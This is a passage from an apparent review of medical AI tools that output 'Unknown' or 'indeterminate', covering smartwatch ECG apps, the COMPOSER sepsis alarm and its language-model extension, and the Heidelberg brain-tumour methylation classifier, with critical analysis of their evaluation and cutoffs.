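| Wouters and colleagues (2025) | Outpatients in AF or sinus rhythm | 10.7%, or 3.3% after three attempts | 10.7%, or 7.4% after three attempts |

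Both 2025 studies were supervised. At home, where nobody corrects the position of a finger, the rates could well be higher. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden*, a 2025 review of six studies set mostly in daily life, found that from 0% to 50.7% of recordings could not be interpreted. Most of those devices tracked the pulse with light instead of recording an ECG, so the range doesn't predict the ECG app's rate. It does show that a single figure from a clinic is a poor guide to the rate in daily life.

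Software updates have reduced the share of unclassified recordings, but it's unclear by how much. Briosa e Gala and colleagues note that in Apple's internal trials the share fell from 12.2% with version 1 to 7.1% with version 2. They also cite a 2024 follow-up from the Basel group, with 247 participants and five smartwatches, that found only a modest reduction over time.

Briosa e Gala and colleagues describe an earlier study in which repeating an unclassified Apple Watch recording reduced the number of Unknowns but also lowered accuracy and produced more false alarms. This would make sense if some of the tracings were ambiguous and not merely noisy, because each repeat is another chance for the algorithm to give a definite result, and the user stops at the first one even if it is wrong.

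A cardiologist can settle most of these cases from the same recording the software couldn't read. In the BASEL study, 955 of 969 recordings (99%) had a determined rhythm after doctors reviewed the inconclusive tracings by hand. Those 969 must be nearly all the study's recordings, since 201 patients on five devices make 1,005, so 99% is not the success rate on the inconclusive tracings alone, which was probably somewhat above 90%. Briosa e Gala and colleagues applied a stricter standard, agreement with the hospital ECG, and doctors met it for 74 of the watch's 97 unclassified tracings.

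### Reporting accuracy when some results are Unknown

Under STARD 2015, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues gave fuller advice in the *BMJ* in 2013. They distinguished invalid results, where the test failed, from valid but inconclusive ones, which lie between positive and negative, and recommended that studies report both instead of dropping them from the analysis. An unreadable ECG tracing is an invalid result, while a clean tracing of a rhythm that the app can't classify is closer to a valid but inconclusive one.

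The checklist doesn't specify which figure to headline. Wouters and colleagues state that their study meets all the STARD criteria, and they disclose their exclusions, but their abstract still reports "100%". A two-by-three table solves most of this with almost no extra work, because readers can compute whichever figure they need. For products like these, the table should be accompanied by the number of attempts allowed and the reasons for the Unknowns.

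The Unknown rate also depends on which outputs a study counts as Unknown. Briosa e Gala and colleagues counted the Apple Watch's results for very high and very low heart rates as "unclassified", whereas Wouters and colleagues counted "low or high heart rate" as sinus rhythm. If Briosa e Gala and colleagues had done the same, the watch's Unknown rate would have fallen from 20% to 15%, and the three patients with complete heart block and a pulse below 50 would have been counted as having a normal rhythm.

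## Unfamiliar patients in a hospital sepsis alarm

An inadequate hospital record is harder to recognize than a blurred photograph of a retina. At any hour of a patient's stay, some blood test results are a day old and other tests have never been done. Most prediction programs fill the gaps with old or average values and then compute a risk, so a patient with a nearly empty record can get a low score that looks as reliable as any other.

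That is dangerous in sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scans every record for warning signs. The software tends to raise many false alarms, and staff who get too many stop paying attention. COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), gives no score for patients unlike those in its training data. Its Unknown label is "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the first tests.

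### From a patient's record to 40 numbers

Every hour, COMPOSER collects 34 vital signs and laboratory results, such as heart rate, temperature and lactate, along with a few background facts such as age. If a measurement has no new value, COMPOSER uses the last one, or the average if the measurement was never taken.

It then discounts old values. COMPOSER rescales each measurement so that the average is zero, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on its age:

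weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the model learns a separate α for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. With α = 1, its value at the start of training, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. With α = 2, the weight falls to 0.54 after six hours, which would suit a fast-changing variable like blood pressure. Because zero is the average, a smaller weight pulls an old value towards the average. A worrying lactate result from yesterday therefore counts for less than the same result from an hour ago.

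COMPOSER's weighting formula also keeps the network from directly using how often a patient is tested, while still accounting for the age of each value. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so a program can learn to predict sepsis from how often staff draw blood. That shortcut fails at a hospital with a different testing routine.

Next, a small neural network called an encoder compresses the weighted values into a list of 40 numbers. Another small network, the predictor, can turn that list into a sepsis risk between 0 and 1. Before the predictor runs, COMPOSER checks whether the list resembles anything in its training data.

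### The test for unfamiliarity

The check is a version of the conformal test for unusual cases, with two reference sets instead of one. Both contain encoded records from the training data, one from patients who were about to develop sepsis and the other from patients who weren't.

COMPOSER treats each record's list of 40 numbers as an arrow and compares two records by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To score how strange a record is, COMPOSER adds up its cosines with all the other records in the set and reverses the sign, so a record that resembles the others gets a very negative score.

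Suppose the septic set has 100 members and a new patient's record has an average cosine of 0.3 with them, so her strangeness is −30. If only four of the 100 members have a strangeness of −30 or higher, her p-value against the septic set is 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04. COMPOSER then repeats the calculation against the non-septic set and withholds the score only if both p-values are 0.05 or lower.

| p-value against septic set | p-value against non-septic set | Result |
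|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | Risk score |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | Risk score |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Risk score |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | Indeterminate |

A patient's resemblance to the septic set means only that the predictor is allowed to score her, not that she has sepsis. The patient in the third row resembles both groups about equally, so her evidence may well be ambiguous, and the test lets the predictor score her.

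The cosine also misses some unfamiliar records because it depends only on an arrow's direction, not its length. An encoded record ten times as extreme as a familiar one, in the same direction, counts as equally familiar. The test can detect an unusual combination of encoded values, but not values that are unusually large or small in their usual proportions.

### How the reference sets protect sensitivity

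Shashikumar and colleagues did not fill the two sets with random patients. They tried many cut-offs for how much missing data a record could have and how badly the predictor could have misjudged it, and kept the cut-offs that gave the highest F2 score. F2 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to sensitivity:

F2 = 5 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (4 × PPV + sensitivity)

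An alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 20% has an F2 of 0.5, as does one with a sensitivity of 60% and a predictive value of 30%. The more common F1 score, which weights the two measures equally, is higher for the second alarm (0.40 against 0.32). Choosing by F2 therefore favours reference sets that accept septic patients for scoring, even if this means more false alarms. The team could also adjust the rejection rates for septic and non-septic patients separately by setting different limits on missing data in the two sets. Because a record is rejected only if it fits neither set, a septic patient with an unusual illness can still get a score by resembling the non-septic set.

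*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on a different use of the method, explains that the usual guarantee requires reference cases that are exchangeable with the new case and weren't used to train the strangeness score. COMPOSER meets neither condition, because the team took its reference records from the encoder's training data and selected ones that were fairly complete and well predicted. The threshold of 0.05 therefore doesn't guarantee that only 5% of familiar patients will get the label. Among intensive care patients, including UCSD patients from the same years as the training data, COMPOSER rejected at least 24.6% of the hours without sepsis.

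Those UCSD patients can't all have been unfamiliar cases. The label seems to work more as a filter for records that are incomplete, unusual or hard to predict, so it mixes insufficient evidence, ambiguous evidence and unfamiliar input. Such a filter may still be useful, but "unlike the training data" describes it only loosely.

Shashikumar and colleagues had good reason to build a separate check for unfamiliar patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a wide range of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on real health records, and almost none convincingly picked out groups of unfamiliar patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), a set of guidelines that uses intensive care records from Amsterdam, warns that purpose-built detectors often miss atypical patients too. Shashikumar and colleagues judged their label mainly by its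 effect on false alarms and missed sepsis. They did not report how many patients known to be unfamiliar the system caught, which is the test Ulmer and colleagues ran.

### Results in six groups of patients

The evaluation used data on 515,720 patients in six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments, at UCSD and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The team trained COMPOSER on 80% of the earlier UCSD patients. They then tested it on the remaining 20%, on UCSD patients from August 2019 to February 2020, and on patients from Emory, which supplied no training data.

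COMPOSER processed more than 6 million hourly windows. It labelled about 20% of the windows from non-septic patients and about 8% of those from septic patients as indeterminate. The rates were higher in intensive care.

| | Non-septic hours labelled indeterminate | Septic hours labelled indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

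The program scores patients again every hour, so one rejection may not matter much. In the median cohort, COMPOSER rejected every septic window for only 1.1% of septic patients. At that rate, about 160 of the 14,454 septic patients in Emory's emergency department would never have had a score during their septic windows. The 1.1% doesn't include patients whose early hours were labeled indeterminate but whose later hours weren't. These patients could still set off an alarm, but it might have come hours earlier without the label.

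COMPOSER raised fewer false alarms at Emory than a plain neural network with the same inputs. The rate was 85.5% lower in intensive care (0.043 versus 0.296 per patient per hour) and 77.9% lower in the emergency department (0.038 versus 0.172). A 20-bed intensive care unit would have fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

The plain network's reported positive predictive value doesn't fit its specificity. In intensive care, specificity rose from 67.0% for the plain network to 90.7% for COMPOSER, but the reported predictive value barely changed, from 23.0% to 24.3%. When only 3% of hours are septic, an alarm with a specificity of 67% and a sensitivity of 80% should have a predictive value of about 7%. The plain network's two figures must have been calculated in different ways. The rise in specificity alone implies about 72% fewer false alarms per non-septic hour, so a large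 improvement seems real, though its exact size is doubtful.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the label, because the plain network also lacked the weighting by age and the rest of COMPOSER's design. The published rates allow only rough bounds. The plain network gave a false alarm in about 33% of non-septic hours in Emory's intensive care units, and COMPOSER withheld its score in roughly a quarter of such hours. If the withheld hours were no more prone to false alarms than the rest, the label removed about a quarter of the false alarms. If every one of them would have produced a false alarm, it removed three-quarters or more. The label could therefore account for anything from a modest share to nearly all of the improvement. Running COMPOSER with the check switched off would have shown how much the label contributed, but the paper's main comparisons don't include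 that version.

UCSD already used a sepsis alert sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, and COMPOSER's advantage over it also depended on the ward. In the intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's alert. In the emergency department, the two had nearly the same false alarm rate (0.047 and 0.05 per patient per hour), and Epic's alert had the higher positive predictive value (35.9% against 20.8%). But COMPOSER's alarms there came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

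### What to do with an indeterminate patient

The 2021 paper acknowledges that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. If staff treat both the same way, the label only silences alarms. The system then abstains without deferring to staff, and a nurse can't tell whether it rated the patient low-risk or couldn't assess the patient.

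Shashikumar and colleagues suggest splitting indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, and mention ordering more laboratory tests as one possible response. The table below shows one plausible way to complete this scheme.

| | Much missing data | Little missing data |
|---|---|---|
| High risk score | Order the missing tests now | Ask a doctor to examine the patient |
| Low risk score | Take overdue measurements on the next round | Continue ordinary observation |

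A patient with a lot of missing data probably has too little evidence for a reliable score, and new measurements could allow COMPOSER to score her. More tests are less likely to help a patient with a complete but strange record, who needs someone to look at her. However, the scheme sorts patients by a score that COMPOSER has just flagged as unreliable. Using that score to decide whom to see first seems reasonable, but using low scores to reassure anyone would mean trusting unreliable scores, which the label was supposed to prevent.

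The team has considered making the software request the missing information itself. In a 2024 newspaper article by Sisson, *Research looks at AI for early detection of sepsis*, Shamim Nemati, one of COMPOSER's developers, said that the program could request additional tests when its uncertainty was high, for example through a pop-up prompting a nurse to take a fresh set of vital signs. Such a prompt would turn the abstention into a deferral with an easy next step, but according to the article it was among the revisions still under way.

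*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a research prototype that goes further by recommending laboratory tests. It predicts a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, then ranks the five missing tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. A doctor can also see how each possible result would change the prediction before ordering the test. This is much more useful than a bare "indeterminate", but reducing uncertainty isn't always worth a blood sample. If the plausible risk runs from 60% to 90% and a test would narrow it to between 70% and 80%, the doctor will probably give antibiotics with or without the test.

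### The indeterminate rate as a warning of change

Shashikumar and colleagues also propose using the label to monitor the program itself. A hospital could track the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases, and a rise would trigger a planned review, which might include retraining the program on local patients. The main advantage is that the hospital would not have to wait for confirmed diagnoses.

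An alternative is to check whether conformal prediction sets still contain the true diagnosis as often as they should, which requires confirmed diagnoses. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, the share of sets containing the true diagnosis fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% when the models were applied to a different population, against a target of 90%. Yet two of the models still gave a single diagnosis for at least 99% of the new patients. A system that defers whenever the set contains two diagnoses would have deferred on almost none of these patients, even though about three-quarters of its answers were wrong. A separate test of how unusual each patient is might catch this kind of failure.

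However, COMPOSER's own results cast some doubt on the indeterminate rate as a warning sign. The rate for non-septic hours varied by only 3.2 percentage points across the three intensive care cohorts and 2.5 across the three emergency cohorts. Performance varied more. At the same alarm threshold, COMPOSER detected 78.1% of septic hours in the held-out UCSD emergency patients but 70.5% in Emory's. Anyone monitoring the indeterminate rate at Emory would have had little reason to investigate.

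Frequent checks also make false warnings more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes monitors that avoid this problem by betting on conformal p-values. In a simple version, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a patient's p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. As long as new patients resemble the old ones, the two outcomes are equally likely and the bet is fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. If patients change so that 80% of p-values fall below 0.5, the money will typically reach 20 units after about 16 patients. COMPOSER's p-values wouldn't work in this scheme without a fresh, unselected reference set, because they aren't evenly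 spread even for familiar patients.

A hospital can't tell from this type of monitor what has gone wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, calls the conformal signal blunt because it doesn't identify the affected patients or distinguish a change in who comes to the hospital from a change in how their symptoms relate to disease. For COMPOSER, a rise in this signal might be due to sicker patients, a new laboratory system that records lactate under a different name, or nurses too busy to take temperatures.

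Recording habits differ enough between hospitals to matter. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, studied predictions of death in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals, plus a second dataset from six units of a single hospital. They picked a measurement whose availability varied widely between sites and calibrated the patients with and without it separately. In the group with worse coverage (the share of prediction sets containing the true outcome), the gap between target and actual coverage shrank by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But when they assessed the 82-hospital dataset one hospital at a time, the gain was smaller for all three of their models, and for one the method widened the gap, so the pooled results had overstated the benefit. If the target is 90% and coverage is 95% at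 one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure meets the target even though each hospital is off by five points. For the same reason, a hospital group that tracks its indeterminate rate should track it separately at each site.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

UCSD switched on COMPOSER's alerts in its two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before with 1,152 from the five months after. When a patient's score exceeded the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart got an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could dismiss the alert, record that treatment was already in progress or notify a doctor. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses chose to notify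 a doctor for just over half of the alerts.

In-hospital mortality among the septic patients was 9.5% after the switch. A statistical model that adjusted for season, crowding and how ill the patients were predicted it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths than predicted. The full recommended package of sepsis care was given to 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

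These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give. Mortality before the switch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction depend on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at one site, a hospital that serves many poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other. Both departments started using COMPOSER on the same day, so there was no comparison group. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

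The study's design couldn't test the Unknown label, because it compared alerts with no alerts. A test would have to compare alerts from a program that can abstain with those from one that can't. Nurses saw an alert only for high scores, so an indeterminate patient would have looked the same on the screen as a low-risk one. Boussina and colleagues don't report how many patients were indeterminate or what happened to them. To detect change, UCSD monitored the median of every input instead of using the indeterminate rate. It also checked sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks.

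Testing the label would be fairly easy. A hospital could run the conformal check on every patient but let it suppress alarms for only a random half. To test deferral, the hospital could show nurses the word "indeterminate" and a suggested next step on some shifts but not others.

### Sending uncertain patients' notes to a language model

COMPOSER-LLM adds a form of deferral that does have measured results. Instead of passing uncertain cases to a person, it passes them to a second program that looks for evidence in the doctors' notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe how it works:

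- If the risk score is below 0.5, nothing happens.
- If the score is above 0.75, the system raises an alarm.
- If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model reads the notes before the system decides.

The middle band contains patients whose vital signs and blood results fit sepsis and other illnesses about equally well. The original test for unfamiliar patients, which COMPOSER-LLM keeps, doesn't address this ambiguity. The notes may contain information missing from the measurements, such as a history of heart failure or a cough that began last week.

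The system uses the language model only to identify signs and symptoms. For each of about 50, it retrieves the five most relevant passages from the notes, prompts the model three times to determine whether the sign is present, and takes the majority answer. A simple formula then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including pulmonary embolism and pancreatitis. The formula multiplies how common each condition is by the probability of every listed sign in someone who has it. The system raises an alarm if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

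On UCSD emergency patients from late 2023, positive predictive value rose from 22.6% with COMPOSER alone to 52.9% with COMPOSER-LLM, while sensitivity fell from 72.9% to 72.1%. For every 100 septic patients, COMPOSER alone would catch 73 and raise about 250 false alarms, while COMPOSER-LLM would catch 72 and raise about 64. In a live run in May and June 2024, with the alerts hidden from staff, positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2% and sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. Because both versions ran on the same patients, this comparison comes much closer than the 2021 comparison to showing what the extra step contributes.

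The structure around the language model mattered too. When the team asked the model directly whether a patient in the uncertain band had sepsis, sensitivity was 34.4% and predictive value was 35.1%. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. Current models are far better, so asking directly might work better today.

The headline figures make the system look better than it would be on a ward, for several reasons. The team counted an alarm as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses for a septic patient, but as false only if it ranked first for a non-septic one. The live system applies the same rule to every patient, so a patient without sepsis for whom it ranked third could set off an alarm that the study wouldn't count as false. The analysis also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity figure leaves out septic patients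 who never reached that level. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* also reports a larger fall in sensitivity, from 76.7% to 72.8%, on the patients used to develop the system.

Some of the "false" alarms were probably still useful. Two doctors on the team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

This kind of deferral takes little staff time, since the language model ran only about ten times a day, but it can make the patient wait, because the notes step can't start until a doctor has written something. In the live run, the system read unfinished notes to shorten the wait.

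UCSD has since put COMPOSER-LLM into use. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares alerts up to July 2024 with alerts from August 2024 to March 2025. The share that staff dismissed with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not significant. Like the 2024 study, this was a before-and-after comparison, and a dismissal is only a rough sign of a false alarm. The abstract also reports 2,539 alerts in about 20 months with the old system and 1,978 in eight months with the new one, which would mean that alerts per month nearly doubled. But Boussina and colleagues had counted 235 a month in the old system's first five months, so the abstract may include only some of the earlier alerts.

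Later work from UCSD and its partners has used the technology for other purposes. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* uses COMPOSER scores to divide patients with suspected sepsis into "possible" and "probable" cases, with no third group. A randomised trial that UC San Diego Health (2026) announced in June used language models to give emergency doctors rapid feedback on how well they had treated severe sepsis, but it did not test the alarm.

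## Brain tumours that match no known class

A pathologist examining a brain tumour must choose among about 100 diagnoses, compared with two possible outputs for a sepsis alarm, and experts looking at the same slide often disagree. The diagnosis affects treatment, since surgery alone can often cure a pilocytic astrocytoma, while a glioblastoma responds poorly to any therapy. The tumour may also belong to a type that nobody has described yet, which would be missing from any program's list.

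*DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) presented a classifier that can return "no match" instead of assigning the tumour to a class. Laboratories around the world now use it, usually calling it the Heidelberg classifier.

### From chemical tags to a score

DNA methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, which helps control which genes a cell uses. A tumour's pattern of tags reflects the kind of cell it grew from and the changes it has acquired since. Laboratories can read the pattern even from small, poorly preserved samples, using a chip that measures what share of the DNA is tagged at each of several hundred thousand sites.

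Capper and colleagues sorted 2,801 reference samples into 91 classes by their DNA methylation patterns. Of these, 82 were tumour classes and nine were control tissue, such as normal or inflamed brain. The team then trained a random forest of 10,000 decision trees on the 10,000 most informative methylation sites. Each tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on individual sites, then votes for one class. Each tree learned from a different random draw of eight samples per class, so that common tumours didn't dominate.

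The share of trees voting for a class isn't calibrated, so a 50% share might nearly always be right for one class but often wrong for another. The team therefore fitted a second model to recalibrate the votes, using forests that had not trained on the sample being scored. These "calibrated scores" add up to 1 across the 91 classes. If the highest score is at least 0.9, the tumour matches that class. Otherwise the result is "no match".

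Some classes are so closely related that the forest often confuses them, usually with no consequence for treatment. The classifier therefore adds up the scores within eight families of such classes. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, give the example of a tumour that scores 0.6 for one subtype of glioblastoma and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No subtype reaches the 0.9 threshold, but the family total is 0.93, so the tumour counts as a glioblastoma even though its subtype is less certain. The report also names the best subtype if it scores at least 0.5. In cross-validation, where each sample is classified by a forest trained without it, counting families instead of classes cut the error rate from 4.28% to 1.14%.

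The 0.9 rule doesn't directly test whether the tumour is on the list. An undescribed tumour gets "no match" only if the trees' votes are spread across classes, and one that resembles a listed class can get a confident wrong answer. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) compared the Heidelberg classifier with one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on samples from 96 children, and both occasionally gave high-confidence labels to tissue that wasn't a tumour. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Genome-wide methylation profiling brings new clarity to brain tumor diagnosis* (2026) describes an extra safeguard for the NIH classifier, a comparison of each tumour with its closest molecular matches.

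### The first 1,155 tumours

Capper and colleagues tried the classifier on 1,155 new tumours, while pathologists diagnosed the same tumours without seeing its results.

| Result | Tumours |
|---|---|
| Material unsuitable for the test | 51 |
| Match, in agreement with the pathologist | 838 |
| Match, and the pathologist's diagnosis changed | 129 |
| Match, disagreement never resolved | 10 |
| No match | 127 |

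The classifier assigned a class to 88% of the tumours tested, or 85% of all those received. The team ran further molecular tests on the 139 tumours where the classifier and the pathologist disagreed, and adopted the classifier's diagnosis for 129 of them. The new diagnosis also changed the tumour's grade in 92 of those 129 cases, raising it in 53 and lowering it in 39.

If the classifier was wrong in all ten unresolved cases, its selective risk was 1%. The true figure could be higher, because the team re-examined only the disagreements and would have missed any case where the pathologist and the classifier made the same mistake. The series also contained many rare and difficult tumours sent in for a second opinion. Five other centres together also changed 12% of their 401 diagnoses, but the rates at individual centres ranged from 6% to 25%.

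### Why a tumour goes unmatched

Often the sample contains too little tumour. The chip reads DNA from every cell in the sample, so normal brain or inflamed tissue dilutes the signal, and the scores for control tissue rise. The Heidelberg laboratory aims for samples with at least 70% tumour cells. Poor-quality DNA can also spoil the result, although in Heidelberg's experience the chemical used to preserve the tissue mattered more than the sample's age. In both cases, a better sample may provide enough evidence to classify the tumour, unless its type is missing from the classifier's list.

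In *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024) studied 1,481 patients in Hamburg to find out why some tumours match no known class. The classifier's best score was at least 0.84 for 82.5% of the tumours, between 0.3 and 0.84 for 12.9%, and below 0.3 for 4.6%. Samples from the 69 tumours in the lowest group contained less tumour tissue. Compared with the middle group, these patients were younger, and more of their samples came from repeat operations after radiotherapy, which alters tissue and so makes the input unfamiliar to the classifier. The amount of DNA made no significant difference.

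Patients in the lowest group also waited longer for a treatment decision, a median of 17 days compared with 9 in the middle group. Among those with glioblastoma, treatment began 38.5 days after surgery, compared with 28 in the middle group and 29 in the top one. Their median survival was 12 months, compared with 18 and 16. Drexler and colleagues conclude that difficulty assigning a diagnosis significantly harms patients. The evidence for slower decisions is convincing, but the evidence for a link to survival is weak. The lowest group had only 22 glioblastomas, and five of them came from repeat operations on patients who had already had radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Treatment also began well within eight weeks, the point after which delay seems to do harm, according to the paper. Still, their advice to plan treatment early when the slide suggests a glioblastoma is sensible.

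When a tumour matches no known class, other tests may still clarify the diagnosis. *Impact of the methylation classifier and ancillary methods on CNS* reports that additional methods resolved the uncertainty in 41.6% of consultation cases with low scores.

### New types among the unmatched tumours

Capper and colleagues plotted their unmatched tumours on a map that places tumours with similar methylation patterns close together. Many lay at the edges of the known classes or in small groups of their own. Two of them, both from girls, lay side by side and had extra copies of the short stretch of chromosome 6 that contains the gene PLAGL1. No other tumour in the study had this change.

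Two cases were only weak evidence of a new class, but the team had put the classifier on a free website, where laboratories could agree to share their data. By October 2024 the classifier had analysed more than 160,000 profiles. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the collection led to new diagnoses. The researchers regularly redrew the map, looked for clusters of tumours that the old version couldn't classify, and checked each cluster against gene sequencing, tissue staining and patients' histories. The current version, 12.8, has 7,495 reference samples and 184 subclasses. One subclass is an embryonal tumour with extra copies of a gene from the PLAG family, which fits the two girls' tumours.

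Another new type, the diffuse glioneuronal tumour with oligodendroglioma-like features and nuclear clusters, is now in the World Health Organization's classification. A third, the glioneuronal tumour with ATRX alteration, often carries gene fusions that existing drugs can target, so recognising it could change a patient's treatment. Capper and colleagues note that pathologists traditionally face pressure to assign every tumour to a described type. If the classifier had done the same, these tumours would have been scattered among the old classes, and the clusters would have been much harder to see. Chow's rule leaves out this benefit of abstaining because it includes only the harms to the patient being diagnosed.

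Many unmatched tumours were common types, though. Version 12.8 gave 97,213 tumours a score of at least 0.7, and the earlier version 11 could classify 82% of these at the same cutoff. Of the roughly 17,500 that version 11 couldn't classify, 24% were common glioblastomas or astrocytomas, which it already listed. Better reference data was enough to classify them. The comparison also overstates version 12.8's advantage, because it leaves out every tumour that the new version couldn't classify. Of the 69 Hamburg tumours that had scored below 0.3, version 12.8 suggested a class for 46, but only six scored above 0.84.

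Sill and colleagues think that few clearly distinct types remain undiscovered. They estimate that, at 1,236 tumours a month, it takes an average of 2.9 years to collect ten cases of a typical rare subclass, or about one tumour in 4,300. They also acknowledge that poorer countries are under-represented in the data, so the list may be less complete for patients there. (Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells the classifier.)

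Version 12.8 extends the idea of families to four levels: subclass, class, family and superfamily. Each level's score is the sum of the scores below it, and the recommended cutoff of 0.9 applies to the family. A tumour can therefore get a broad diagnosis when the narrow one is uncertain. In *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool*, 135 of 163 children's tumours (82.8%) reached the cutoff. The 163 exclude 19 samples that matched control tissue, a result that does little to help diagnose a tumour. Including them lowers the share to 74%.

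A "no match" result can also change when the classifier is updated. The Heidelberg team reanalyses old data when a new version comes out, and *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* (2026) recommends that every report state the version used, because a changed result may reflect a new list of classes rather than a change in the tumour.

### The dispute over 0.9 and 0.84

Capper and colleagues used the reference samples to choose the cutoff. For each sample, they recorded whether the highest-scoring class was correct, then tested how well different cutoffs separated right answers from wrong ones.

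| Cutoff | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.958 | 82.7% | 100% |

The lower cutoff gives the highest sum of the two percentages, and the higher one excludes every wrong answer. The team chose 0.9, between the two, partly because routine samples score a little lower than reference samples. Many hospitals use 0.84 instead.

An error rate of 1.14% means about 32 wrong answers among the 2,801 reference tumours. Lowering the cutoff from 0.958 to 0.836 raises the number of right answers accepted from about 2,290 to about 2,590, and the number of wrong answers accepted from zero to two. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about 30 of those 300 or so extra answers would have been wrong, so the scores seem too low on clean samples.

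The case for 0.84 is weaker than it looks because the test was easy. The references were typical, well-preserved tumours whose true classes were all on the list. The test therefore can't show how often an undescribed tumour would score between 0.84 and 0.9 and be wrongly matched to a class, which is the mistake a "no match" label should prevent.

Results from patients are somewhat reassuring. In *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours*, 179 tumours scored above 0.84. Of these, 45 got a new diagnosis, and only four results (2%) were of no use. That is too few failures to tell whether a cutoff of 0.84 is worse than one of 0.9.

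| Tumours | Cutoff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Capper and colleagues, 1,104 new tumours | 0.9 | 88% |
| Drexler and colleagues, 1,481 patients | 0.84 | 82.5% |
| 240 children in a population-based study | 0.84 | 78% |
| Consultation cases | 0.84 | 66.4% |
| 325 adult tumours at one centre | 0.84 | 55% |

The data on the 240 children come from *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*. Coverage in the table is highest at the strictest cutoff, so the mix of patients and sample quality must affect coverage more than the choice between 0.84 and 0.9.

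Under Chow's rule, a cutoff of 0.9 is right if a "no match" does a tenth as much harm as a wrong diagnosis, and 0.84 is right if it does about a sixth as much. This treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful, but mistaking a glioblastoma for a pilocytic astrocytoma does far more harm than confusing two slow-growing tumours with similar treatment.

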